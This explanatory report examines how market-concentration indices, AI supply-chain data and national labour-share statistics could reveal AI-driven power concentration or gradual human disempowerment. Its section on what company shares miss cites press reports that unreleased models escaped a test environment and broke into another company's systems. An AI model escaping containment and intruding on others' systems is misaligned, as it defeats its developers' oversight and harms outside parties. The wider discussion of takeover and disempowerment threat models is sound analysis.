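# Detecting concentrated AI influence through economic and media statistics

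## What counts as concentrated AI influence, and how can a statistic show it?

Concentrated AI influence is a situation in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or a few actors controlling them, can change many other people's decisions or outcomes. Nobody can observe this situation directly, so people who want to know whether it is developing rely on indicators, which are measurable quantities that serve as evidence about it. Candidates include the market shares of AI suppliers, the share of national income that goes to workers, the proportion of new web pages written by machines, and the range of news outlets that chatbots cite.

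Most of the statistics that could show concentrated AI influence were in use before anyone worried about it. American competition authorities have used a concentration index to judge mergers since 1982, statistical agencies have tracked wages for even longer, and media researchers routinely measure audiences. Using these statistics to look for signs that people are losing influence over decisions is a newer idea. It is difficult because the same statistics also change when people simply adopt a useful product. If every doctor in a hospital starts dictating notes to the same AI program, the supplier's market share rises, though the doctors may have handed over only the typing.

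### Two concerns under one name

One concern is that a few individuals, firms or governments might gain power over everyone else because they control the best AI. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe the extreme version as a scenario with three components: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Nearly all the available figures concern the first component, acquisition. For example, a supplier's share of the chip market is evidence that the supplier has acquired something, but it doesn't show whether anyone has lost out as a result or could reverse the gain.

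*Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Somebody has to persuade all those people that the project is at least acceptable. An organisation that can use AI workers instead no longer has to persuade them, and the organisations with the best AI gain most. By the article's count, no country today earns more than a quarter of global GDP and no company earns as much as 1 percent, which gives a rough idea of how far the world is from extreme concentration of power.

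The other concern, raised by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) in *Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, even if nobody plans it and no single AI system misbehaves. They think institutions serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably well fed, educated and cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. The closest thing to a natural experiment is the "rentier state", a government that lives on oil revenue, so it depends less on taxpayers and tends to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make firms and ministries less dependent on people too,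 because those that hand decisions to AI will outperform those that hold back, until the rest have to follow.

Market concentration and the loss of human decision-making can occur separately, so a statistic suited to one may miss the other altogether. If ten thousand small companies each let their own copy of a freely available AI model set prices, hire staff and choose suppliers, people would no longer make most of the decisions. Every measure of market concentration would still be low, because no company dominates. By contrast, a single firm might sell the only good translation program in the world to customers who check its work and could manage without it. That market would be completely concentrated, though people would have handed over very little of their judgment.

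Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich or get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. GDP grows, public services improve, and crime may fall, so the usual measures of national success would all look good during the change that worries these researchers.

### What an actor holds and what an actor changes

Political scientists faced this measurement problem long before AI. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl tried to define power precisely enough to measure it. He started from the intuitive idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Suppose a person standing on a street corner "commands" passing drivers to keep to the right. The drivers comply, but the person has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A police officer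 who diverts the drivers down a side street does have power over them.

Dahl split the idea into parts. The *base* of an actor's power is everything the actor could exploit to affect someone else: money, office, patronage, charm. Dahl called the base "inert, passive", because it does nothing until somebody uses it. The *means* are the threats, promises or appeals by which the actor uses it. The *scope* is the set of responses the actor can bring about. The *amount* of power is a difference between two probabilities:

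M = p₁ − p₂

p₁ is the chance that B responds in a certain way when A acts, and p₂ is the chance of the same response when A does nothing. If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes after the President appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance without the appeal, then M, the difference between the two, is 0.3. When the two probabilities are equal, M is zero and there is no power relation, even if A has great resources.

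Most available AI statistics measure bases of power, things a company holds such as revenue, computing capacity, market share and share of users. Audience figures go further by showing what Dahl called a connection between the actor and the people affected, which is necessary for power but doesn't prove it. Measuring the effect itself requires an estimate of p₂, what people would have done without the AI system, and company accounts don't include one.

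Dahl thought the study of resources would remain indispensable. But researchers compare resources because they assume that differences in them are likely to produce differences in behaviour, so the comparison is only as good as that assumption. For AI, the assumption is sometimes quite good. A firm that supplies nearly all of some essential input can presumably raise its price or refuse to sell. The assumption is weaker for something like a writing assistant, where a user can ignore every suggestion.

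Even data on behaviour can mislead. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions matched each senator's votes between 1946 and 1954. Dahl called the flaw in this method the problem of the chameleon. A senator with no opinions who guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way would rank at the top, although the Senate has power over the senator. Many AI systems are chameleons by design. Suppose loan officers' decisions match a program's recommendations 95 percent of the time. If engineers trained the program on those officers' past decisions, it would match them nearly as often even if the officers never saw its recommendations. M could therefore be close to zero despite the high agreement rate.

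Dahl confined power to relations among people and their organisations. This covers the worry about a few powerful actors but leaves out an AI system that nobody directs. However, Dahl also noted that M does not depend on what A intends. If a pricing program changes what a thousand landlords charge, one can ask how rents would have moved without it, whether or not anyone wanted the result. Dahl's formula can therefore be applied to Kulveit and colleagues' concern, although his definition would have to be extended to include AI systems as actors.

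Power also has no single scale. Dahl compared a professor who can get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon with a police department that can stop half the illegal parking near the professor's office. We can't say which has more power unless we decide that the two sets of people and responses are comparable, and that decision depends on the purpose of the research. Designers of a composite index of AI power would have to make many decisions of this kind to combine market shares, news audiences and government contracts into one score.

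### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues propose a research agenda that lists things to measure, sorted by the institution they might affect, but gives no formulas. They also admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people in the first place.

The proposed economic measures start with the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work, which has stayed around 60 percent in the United States for over a century. Another is AI's share of GDP, which statisticians would record separately from labour and capital, the two categories economists usually use to divide income. Without a separate category, money that moves from a clerk's wages to a software supplier's profits looks like any other gain for capital. The fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI and the scale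 of unsupervised AI spending would show how much decision-making has passed to AI. A further measure would track how wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and those that still rely mainly on people.

The decision measures reflect AI influence more directly than the income measures, but they are much harder to collect. A company knows what it pays in wages, but it may have no record of whether a manager weighed an AI system's recommendation or just clicked "approve". "Unsupervised" is also ambiguous, since it could mean anything from no human review to a monthly glance at the invoices.

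The central proposed measure for culture is the proportion of widely consumed content that AI, rather than people, primarily created. The restriction to widely consumed content matters because AI can fill a million web pages that nobody opens, so a count of pages may give a very different answer from a count weighted by readers. Other proposed measures include the prevalence and depth of personal relationships between people and AI systems, changes in how ideas pass from person to person, and tests of whether leading AI systems can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or invent ideologies. Unlike the other measures, a test run as an experiment with a control group estimates p₂ directly, but only for the people in the experiment and not for society at large.

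The political indicators are the least precise. One is the complexity of legislation, on the reasoning that people cannot easily contest laws they don't understand. Others are the role of AI in legal processes, policy formation, the police and the military, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Complexity is easy to compute but a rather poor guide to AI influence, since tax codes confused citizens long before language models existed. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is what we would most like to know, but political scientists disagree about how to measure it even when AI is not involved.

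Kulveit and colleagues also want someone to monitor the links between these systems, because they expect a loss of influence in one to spread to the others. They give three reasons. First, institutions can influence each other for good or bad. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both public policy and public attitudes. Second, attempts to fix one system can shift the burden to another. If governments tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, people become dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on their taxes. Third, companies, newsrooms and ministries have much the same incentive to replace people with something cheaper and faster, so there is little reason to expect one of them to resist while the others change.

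This argument rests on mechanism and historical examples, and nobody has yet measured the spread. The same channels can carry corrections, as when voters get a legislature to regulate an industry. But if the argument is even partly right, separate dashboards for markets, media and government could each show a modest change and miss the total. The paper therefore suggests tracking AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation, where economic power turns into political power.

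### Four ways to measure concentration

To study the first concern, about a few powerful actors, statisticians can use formulas that economists settled on decades ago. These summarise how unequally something is divided among its holders, and they apply to computing power, news audiences and government contracts as well as to sales.

The simplest measure of concentration is the four-firm ratio (CR4), the combined share of the four largest firms or owners. Econlib's *Industrial Concentration* gives the example of a ten-firm industry with shares of 25, 15, 12, 10, 10, 8, 7, 5, 5 and 3 percent, so CR4 is 25 + 15 + 12 + 10 = 62 percent. CR4 does not reflect how the top four divide their combined share. An industry with one firm at 50 percent, twelve at 4 percent and one at 2 percent also has a CR4 of 62 percent, but few people would call the two industries equally concentrated.

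The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) fixes this by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones. The index approaches zero when there are many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. It is 1,366 for Econlib's industry and 2,696 for the one with the dominant firm.

If four AI suppliers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. This means that two purchases picked at random from this market have a 30 percent chance of having gone to the same supplier. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives an example of four firms with more equal shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, for which the HHI is 2,600.

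Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number, which is how many equal-sized holders would produce the same concentration. Here it is 10,000 ÷ 3,000, or about 3.3, compared with the four firms actually in the market. Political scientists use the same calculation to count the parties in a parliament, so that a dozen tiny parties barely raise the count in a system dominated by two large ones.

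The HHI also makes mergers easy to assess. If firms with shares a and b combine, (a + b)² replaces a² + b² in the index, which rises by 2ab. A merger of the two smallest suppliers in the example adds 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points, and a merger of the two largest adds 2 × 40 × 30 = 2,400. *Guideline 1* of the US Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and presumes that a merger harms competition if it leaves the market above that level and adds more than 100 points. Five equal firms give an HHI of 2,000 and six give 1,667, so a market of equal firms is highly concentrated if it has five or fewer. The presumption is a reason to examine a merger more closely, and the companies can rebut it. Regulators chose the thresholds to assess competition, not political or cultural influence.

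The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income, measures inequality rather than concentration. It is the average gap between all pairs of holders, divided by twice the average holding. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one holder among many has everything. For the four suppliers it is 0.25. Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) explains that a measure of equality gives the same result for a market of four equal firms as for one of a thousand, while a measure of concentration has to give different results.

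The difference can reverse a conclusion:

| Market shares (percent) | CR4 | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100 | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| 40, 30, 30 (two smallest merge) | 100 | 3,400 | 2.9 | 0.07 |
| 70, 20, 10 (two largest merge) | 100 | 5,400 | 1.9 | 0.40 |
| 50, 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0 |
| One hundred firms with 1 each | 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

When the two smallest of four suppliers merge, the market loses a competitor, but the Gini coefficient falls because the three remaining suppliers are closer in size. CR4 stays at 100% because the four firms already held the whole market. Markets for advanced AI often have only a handful of serious suppliers, so the HHI and the effective number are better measures there. The Gini coefficient is more useful for a large, fixed population, such as when measuring how evenly a country's households or towns use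 AI.

None of the four statistics measures the second concern. They all describe the distribution of a total among its holders, so a market in which people make every decision can have the same HHI as one in which people make none.

### Three questions for any indicator

Readers can largely evaluate a new statistic about AI's influence by asking what its compilers counted, what baseline they compared it with, and what besides AI could have changed the figure.

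The HHI depends on which layer of the industry is measured. Suppose the four suppliers in the example are chatbot companies, and all four rent the same underlying model from a fifth firm. The HHI is 3,000 across chatbots but 10,000 across models. The boundary of the market matters just as much. A company with 40 percent of all chatbot use might have only 10 percent of all the ways people look things up, which would reduce its contribution to the index from 1,600 points to 100. Both calculations can be correct, but a company facing a regulator will prefer the wider market.

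Judging whether a concentration figure is high requires a baseline. *Still Insignificant* (2025), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, provides one for CR4, the share of sales held by an industry's four largest firms. In US Economic Census data for 2022, CR4 was 80 percent or higher in only 42 of 889 industries, or 4.7 percent, so an AI market at that level would be unusually concentrated for the US economy. However, official concentration data come out only twice a decade, according to the Federal Reserve's *A note on industry concentration measurement* (2023), and that is slow compared with the pace of change in AI. The note tests a faster substitute, which divides the sales reported by the largest listed companies by the government's estimate of sales for the whole industry. This gives accurate annual figures only if the leading firms are publicly traded and their reported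 sales measure the same thing as the government's estimate.

Many other things could usually have moved the figure. In ITIF's data, about 52 percent of industries became more concentrated between 2017 and 2022, and 48 percent became less so. Most of that period came before the public had chatbots, so a rise in an industry's concentration after AI arrives is, taken alone, roughly as likely as not even without AI. The labour share can fall because of trade or rents, and legislation can get longer because legislators add exemptions. The best remedy is to find a stand-in for Dahl's p₂, such as similar firms that did not adopt the AI system, or the same agency's decisions in the years before it did.

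## How concentrated is the supply of AI, and why do the estimates differ?

Estimates published in 2026 put the HHI for AI models between 360, the level of a market with about 28 equal competitors, and 5,539, which is close to a duopoly. The researchers all used the same formula but got different answers because they counted different things, some of which have little to do with sales.

Most of the figures come from three papers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the industry, from language models down to the metals in chips. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, followed the market for running language models for customers from 2023 to 2026. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, built a network of the organisations that supply, fund or work with one another. They report the index on a scale from 0 to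 1, so the table below shows their results multiplied by 10,000.

In the table, a token is a chunk of text, usually a word or part of one, and companies charge for AI models by the token. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. OpenRouter is a platform that lets programmers send requests to models from dozens of companies.

| What the estimate covers | Unit counted | Date | HHI | Effective number | Source |
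|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Reported relationships per company | Nov 2022–Oct 2026 | 360 | 27.6 | Cen and colleagues |
| Computing hardware | Reported relationships per company | Nov 2022–Oct 2026 | 540 | 18.4 | Cen and colleagues |
| Frontier-model developers | Models released per organisation | 2025 | about 490 | 20 | Akimitsu |
| Model use on OpenRouter | Tokens per developer | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 | Akimitsu |
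| Cloud services | Revenue per company | 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 | Akimitsu |
| Model services | Market share per company, source not stated | Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 | Du |
| Model services | Market share per company, source not stated | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 | Du |
| Nationality of frontier developers | Models released per country | Jan–July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 | Akimitsu |
| Fast memory for AI chips | Market share per supplier | 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 | Akimitsu |
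| Advanced chip packaging | Market share per supplier | 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 | Akimitsu |

### What each figure counts

Du and Akimitsu measure roughly the same market a few months apart, but Du's concentration index of 2,086 is equivalent to fewer than five equal-sized competitors, while Akimitsu's 1,149 is equivalent to nearly nine. OpenAI has 34 percent of the market in Du's figures, while no company reaches 20 percent in Akimitsu's. Akimitsu's shares come from OpenRouter. Du's data section lists sources for prices, training costs and model launches but none for market shares, so readers can't tell which customers or products those shares cover.

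OpenRouter's data leave out requests that customers send straight to a developer or through a cloud company, models that firms run on their own machines, and all consumer apps and websites, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. The 1,149 figure therefore excludes, for example, someone asking ChatGPT for a recipe. OpenRouter's users presumably chose it because it makes switching between models easy, so they probably switch more readily than other customers.

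They can also switch all at once. In July the largest developer on the platform had 19 percent of tokens. In the week to 29 November, one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek processed 100 trillion of the platform's 252 trillion tokens (Liu 2026, *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*). That share of almost 40 percent contributes about 1,575 points to the HHI, more than the whole platform's index in July. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put a second DeepSeek model at about 13 trillion tokens a week, which brings the company's share to roughly 45 percent and its contribution to about 2,000 points. The platform therefore went from well below the current American threshold for high concentration, 1,800, to above it in four months. The leading model's volume then fell by 28 percent in a week.

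DeepSeek's lead is smaller when measured in dollars rather than tokens. Its leading model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, and such models tend to be cheap. Open-weight models handled 78 percent of tokens in late November, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), but closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money. These shares imply that customers paid about ten times as much per token for closed models.

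Token counts also give heavy weight to AI agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. By November, accounts that behaved like agents produced 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens and 54 percent of its spending, but only 21 percent of its requests. The average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a human one, largely because agents send earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at each step. A developer's share of tokens can therefore rise a great deal because its customers' agents resend a lot of text.

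Other sources give very different figures for open models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they processed 56 percent of tokens in August on the gateway run by Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (Open Source Initiative) cites a Mozilla report that puts their share at 20 percent of tokens and 4 percent of revenue. These figures cover different customers and different months, and open models' share was growing quickly in 2026, so part of the difference is probably real change over time.

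Open models also make it unclear who the supplier is. DeepSeek trains its models, but other companies can host them, and several often compete to serve the same one. Tokens should count towards the host if the concern is that a company could raise prices or cut people off, because DeepSeek can't switch off a copy on someone else's servers. Tokens should count towards DeepSeek, wherever the model runs, if the concern is that one model's habits and biases reach a large share of users.

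*Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) considers four possible bases for market shares: turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic. None is likely to cover the whole market, and they can't be added together because they have no common unit. Turnover misses people who use a free chatbot, and web traffic misses requests that one program sends to another. Downloads exist only for models that developers let people download, and one download might serve a single student or a million customers.

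Download studies can still be informative about open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers 851,000 models, which account for 97.6 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. It reports a steep fall in the share of US companies such as Google and Meta, and gains for Chinese and unaffiliated developers. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) looked at about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. But OpenAI's best-known products are closed, so neither study could show whether the company had come to dominate the supply of closed models.

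Lawyers in a competition case normally define the market, calculate shares, and then judge whether a company has power. Thomas concludes that when nobody can measure shares properly, these steps merge into one, and lawyers have to ask directly how competition works and how a company affects it. Thomas wants more research, especially surveys, to help answer that. This direct approach would bring competition law closer to Dahl's method of measuring effects instead of resources.

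Counting model releases produces some of the lowest and highest figures in the table. Akimitsu's index of 490 counts every frontier model equally, so a company with five unused models counts for more than a company with one widely used model. Grouping the same kind of data by country raises the index to 5,539, but that figure is based on only 23 models released by July 2026, and one more release would move a country's share by about four percentage points. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones released 68, which gives an index of a little over 4,000. Two governments could therefore regulate most frontier developers between them, even though no developer is close to dominating the list.

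The figure of 360 from Cen and colleagues is the least comparable with the others. Their software searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 model developers, and a language model then extracted the relationships they described. A company's share is the fraction of these relationships, counted monthly, that involve it. Amazon's agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic therefore counts as much in a given month as IBM's decision to build OpenAI's models into its consulting software. Cen and colleagues say that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration.

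They also report that concentration is rising, but not all of their measures support this. The Gini coefficient and the share held by the top tenth of companies have both risen since late 2023. The effective number has risen too, which indicates lower concentration because it rises when the HHI falls. This can happen when many small companies join a network with a few very busy ones, because the newcomers widen the gap between large and small companies while reducing the large ones' share of the total.

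### Where the market ends

Competition authorities usually define a market by asking which products customers would switch to if a supplier raised its price slightly. The definition can determine whether concentration appears to be rising or falling. Akimitsu cites work by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that US concentration rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014, presumably because a chain that opens a shop in a new town gains national share while giving local shoppers another option.

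Language models may not all belong in one market. In March 2026, Du found prices from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens, a 15,000-fold range. A company that sorts customer emails might switch between cheap models over a small price difference, while a company designing a drug might pay far more for the most capable model. Liu noted that even as DeepSeek's token volume surged, non-Chinese models held all top ten places on an intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. An HHI for all models could therefore indicate a competitive market even if buyers with the hardest problems had only a few suppliers.

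The choice of market boundary also matters when judging AI's effect on society. Suppose one company supplies every model that courts use to summarise evidence, but courts buy only 0.1 percent of the world's tokens. Those sales would barely affect a global HHI, even though the company could have considerable influence over the courts.

### "Highly" or "moderately" concentrated

Du describes the fall in HHI from 4,558 in 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026 as a move from "highly" to "moderately" concentrated. This is correct under the 2010 US merger guidelines, which set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered it to 1,800, which Akimitsu, writing in August 2026, treats as the current threshold. By this standard, Du's market was highly concentrated on both dates.

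The label affects how the agencies treat mergers. If OpenAI, with Du's 34 percent share, bought a rival with 2 percent, the index would rise by 2 × 34 × 2 = 136 points, to 2,222. The agencies would presume harm to competition under the 2023 guidelines, but not under the 2010 guidelines, because the index would still be below 2,500.

Du's four-firm ratio also fell, from about 95 percent to 81 percent. That is still high by US standards, since fewer than one US industry in twenty reached 80 percent in the 2022 census. The comparison slightly exaggerates how unusual AI's concentration is, because Du's market is narrower than most census industries and narrow markets tend to have fewer suppliers.

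### What company shares miss

The HHI is calculated as if every company were independent. If an investor with 15 percent of a market buys a large minority stake in a developer with 20 percent, the index doesn't change, whereas a merger of the two would raise it by 2 × 15 × 20 = 600 points. A stake's effect on competition usually lies between these cases, depending on what control it brings, so an analyst could calculate the index both ways and report the range.

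This matters because the largest companies in AI have invested in one another. Cen and colleagues collected articles reporting that Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, beginning with a $1.25 billion minority stake, and that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft also sell computing capacity and AI models of their own. A stake can give an investor information about a competitor, a say in its decisions or a reason to want it to do well, and a table of market shares doesn't show which of these applies.

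Even the size of some of these deals is hard to establish. In February 2026, 31 articles in the dataset covered an investment in OpenAI by the chip company Nvidia. One reported a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, which Nvidia's chief executive said was "never a commitment", and another reported that the companies were close to a deal for about $20 billion. Relationships between companies can also loosen, and by April one article described Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as transactional and no longer exclusive.

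Investments can also distort revenue shares. If a chip company invests in a developer that spends the money on the company's chips, the company's sales rise even though no outside customer has bought anything. Cen and colleagues list this kind of circular financing as a possible warning sign in their network, but they say some loops are normal in a healthy industry.

Models that a company uses only internally don't appear in any of these statistics, because they have no customers, downloads or web traffic. They can still affect people outside the company. In July 2026, according to press reports in the same dataset, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. If a company kept its best model for its own research and sold a weaker one, its sales would understate its advantage. Outsiders can measure internal use only if developers disclose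 it.

Market shares also show little about the terms a supplier offers its customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that if other businesses come to depend on a few suppliers of inference (running a trained model to produce answers), those suppliers could shut out competitors without changing their posted prices. They could, for example, give a rival app slower responses or withhold useful features from it. If the rival had nowhere else to go, it would keep buying, and the supplier's share would stay the same. The claim is conditional, and share figures could not confirm or refute it. A regulator would have to compare the service a supplier gives its own apps with the service it gives everyone else's.

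### The case that competition is working

OpenAI's decline more than accounts for the fall in Du's index. Its 65 percent share contributed 4,225 of the 4,558 points in early 2023, while its 34 percent share contributed 1,156 points in early 2026. Other companies' combined contribution rose from about 330 points to 930 over the same period, as a handful of them became large. DeepSeek's share grew from nothing to 13 percent in 18 months. We would hope to see this pattern in a market where customers can leave the leader.

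Prices show a similar pattern. Du calculates that the price of a token fell about 600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. The pace changed around May 2024, when DeepSeek entered at $0.14 per million tokens and OpenAI offered roughly GPT-4's performance for $5 instead of $30. Early in 2025, DeepSeek offered a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, for $0.55 per million tokens, while OpenAI charged $15. Du infers that OpenAI's price had reflected market power more than cost.

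That inference assumes that DeepSeek wasn't selling at a loss. The general fall in prices is also weaker evidence of competition than it looks, because even a monopolist usually cuts its price somewhat when its costs fall sharply, and Du attributes essentially all of the fall in costs to better software and model design. Du also found no clear downward trend in the prices of the most expensive models, so buyers who need the best model have gained less from falling prices than buyers who need a cheap one.

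More recent data from OpenRouter support the view that suppliers can't count on keeping their customers. In the first week of December 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the most popular model on the platform. A year later no xAI model was in the top ten. The number of companies running models on the platform rose from 78 to 131 over the year, and the average price per token fell 84 percent between early January and late November.

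These figures also suggest that DeepSeek's 45 percent share is not alarming by itself. In a market where customers switch easily, the HHI can jump because one company has made a cheaper product. The economist Carl Shapiro, whom Akimitsu cites, makes the general point that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, so one has to find out why it rose. If customers stayed after DeepSeek raised its price or its model got worse, that would be evidence of its power.

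Some economists and lawyers expect the competition to be temporary. They think AI may be a natural monopoly, a market in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. A frontier model, like a railway, is expensive to build, but serving one more customer is cheap. A company with more users may also collect more data, which improves its models and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject this view in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. The evidence so far mostly supports them, since OpenAI lost about half its share despite having the most users and a large head start. But that evidence covers only three years, during which training costs have risen steeply.

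### The case that control has moved to chips, cloud or capital

Akimitsu's main finding is that the market for models can have many competitors even when there is a bottleneck further up the supply chain. The index is 1,149 for models and 1,410 for cloud services, but 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, which only three companies make. It is 8,100 for advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 percent of it. It reaches the maximum of 10,000 for the machines that print the finest circuits, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

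Akimitsu gives no HHI for AI chips, but Nvidia has about 86 percent of the market. That share alone contributes 86², or 7,396 points, so the chip market's HHI can't be lower than that. Every developer that buys from Nvidia could lose access at the same time, and none of the HHI figures for models reflect this risk. Google designs chips for its own use, though, so developers' dependence on Nvidia varies more than a single market share suggests.

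Part of this pattern comes from where Akimitsu draws the boundaries. Akimitsu defines advanced packaging as CoWoS, TSMC's own process, so TSMC's high share follows partly from the definition. "Cloud services", by contrast, is a broad category that includes ordinary website hosting. Akimitsu replies that buyers have no substitute for any of the narrow steps. Substitutability is the right criterion for defining a market, and the argument seems convincing for ASML's machines. It would be more convincing for the other layers if the paper had tested how quickly buyers could switch.

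Akimitsu also changes the unit for minerals, counting countries instead of companies. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, which gives an index of 9,804 even if many Chinese companies compete to make it. That index is relevant to what the Chinese government could do, and its proper comparison is the 5,539 for developers' nationality.

Price statistics would be a poor way to detect power over such an input. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in its price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. If gallium were one-thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add only about 0.1 percent, too little for anyone downstream to notice. But if the chip can't work without gallium, losing the supply stops production. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to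 the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. In Dahl's terms, these restrictions turned a base of power, which had shown up only in production statistics, into a means.

Such concentration can be reversible. China holds 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but does 93 percent of the processing, so the bottleneck comes from where companies built refineries rather than from geology. Other countries could build their own refineries, though Akimitsu expects this to take years, partly because investors fear that the established producer would undercut them.

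The evidence is weaker for cloud services. The three largest companies have 63 percent of revenue, and the market's concentration score of 1,410 is below the American threshold for high concentration. But Akimitsu uses revenue as an acknowledged proxy for who owns computing capacity. Revenue leaves out the machines that a company uses to train and run its own models, which is the capacity one would want to know about if a few companies were pulling ahead. *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*, from the German think tank cep, describes a different risk, that switching costs and vertical integration (one company owning several layers of the supply chain) could concentrate power. A cloud company with a modest market share could still have considerable power over customers who would need a year to move their data.

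The available figure suggests that capital is less concentrated than the other parts of the network Cen and colleagues measured. The HHI for investment is only 120, the lowest of any part. But it is based on the number of deals, so a small stake in a start-up counts as much as Microsoft's billions in OpenAI. Finding out whether a few investors control AI would require weighting each deal by its size and voting rights, and many of those terms are private.

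*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures for the AI market, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build one. Companies that sell chips and computing capacity do well in all four. In the future with the most competition among developers, models are as cheap and interchangeable as generic medicines, but they still run on hardware from a few suppliers. These scenarios show only that competition among developers could plausibly coexist with concentrated hardware supply. If so, a falling HHI for models would not show whether power over AI was spreading out or moving to the companies that make the chips.

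## Can national economic accounts show AI displacing people's economic influence?

National accounts are the official record of what a country produces, who buys it and who receives the income. Unlike market shares, they can show whether income is shifting from workers to owners of capital. It is shifting that way in the United States, where workers' share of business income in the third quarter of 2026 was the lowest since the series began in 1947. But most of the fall came before AI chatbots became widely used, and the accounts don't record AI separately, so they can't show how much of the rest it caused.

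### Why the labour share could matter

Consumer spending is about 70 percent of US GDP, and most people earn their spending money by working, so wages let workers decide much of what the economy produces. A job also gives them bargaining power, because an employer who can't easily replace them has to worry that they will strike or quit. Governments tax wages, so they have a reason to want a large and productive workforce. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all three sources of influence at once if it replaces human labour.

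The labour share is a rough measure of how much of this influence people have. In Dahl's terms, it measures a base of power. The share can fall even as workers get richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60. If output doubles and pay rises to 80, workers can buy a third more, but the labour share falls from 60 to 40 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

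People could keep their purchasing power by owning shares or receiving government payments, which the labour share doesn't count. Such income would replace lost wages but not bargaining power, since a person living on a state benefit has no labour to withhold. The labour share also counts a chief executive's salary in the same way as a cleaner's. If AI companies paid a few engineers very large salaries, the labour share would rise even though most workers had gained nothing.

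### A fall that started before AI

The US labour share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It had stayed roughly between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010.

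A second measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total of all income earned in the country. It fell to 49.6 percent in the same quarter, which puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The first measure is higher partly because it covers only businesses outside farming and counts some of the income of self-employed people as pay for work. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of around 60 percent comes from another dataset. The ten-point gap between their figure and the latest 49.6 percent is largely due to different definitions, so comparing the two would overstate the fall in workers' share of income.

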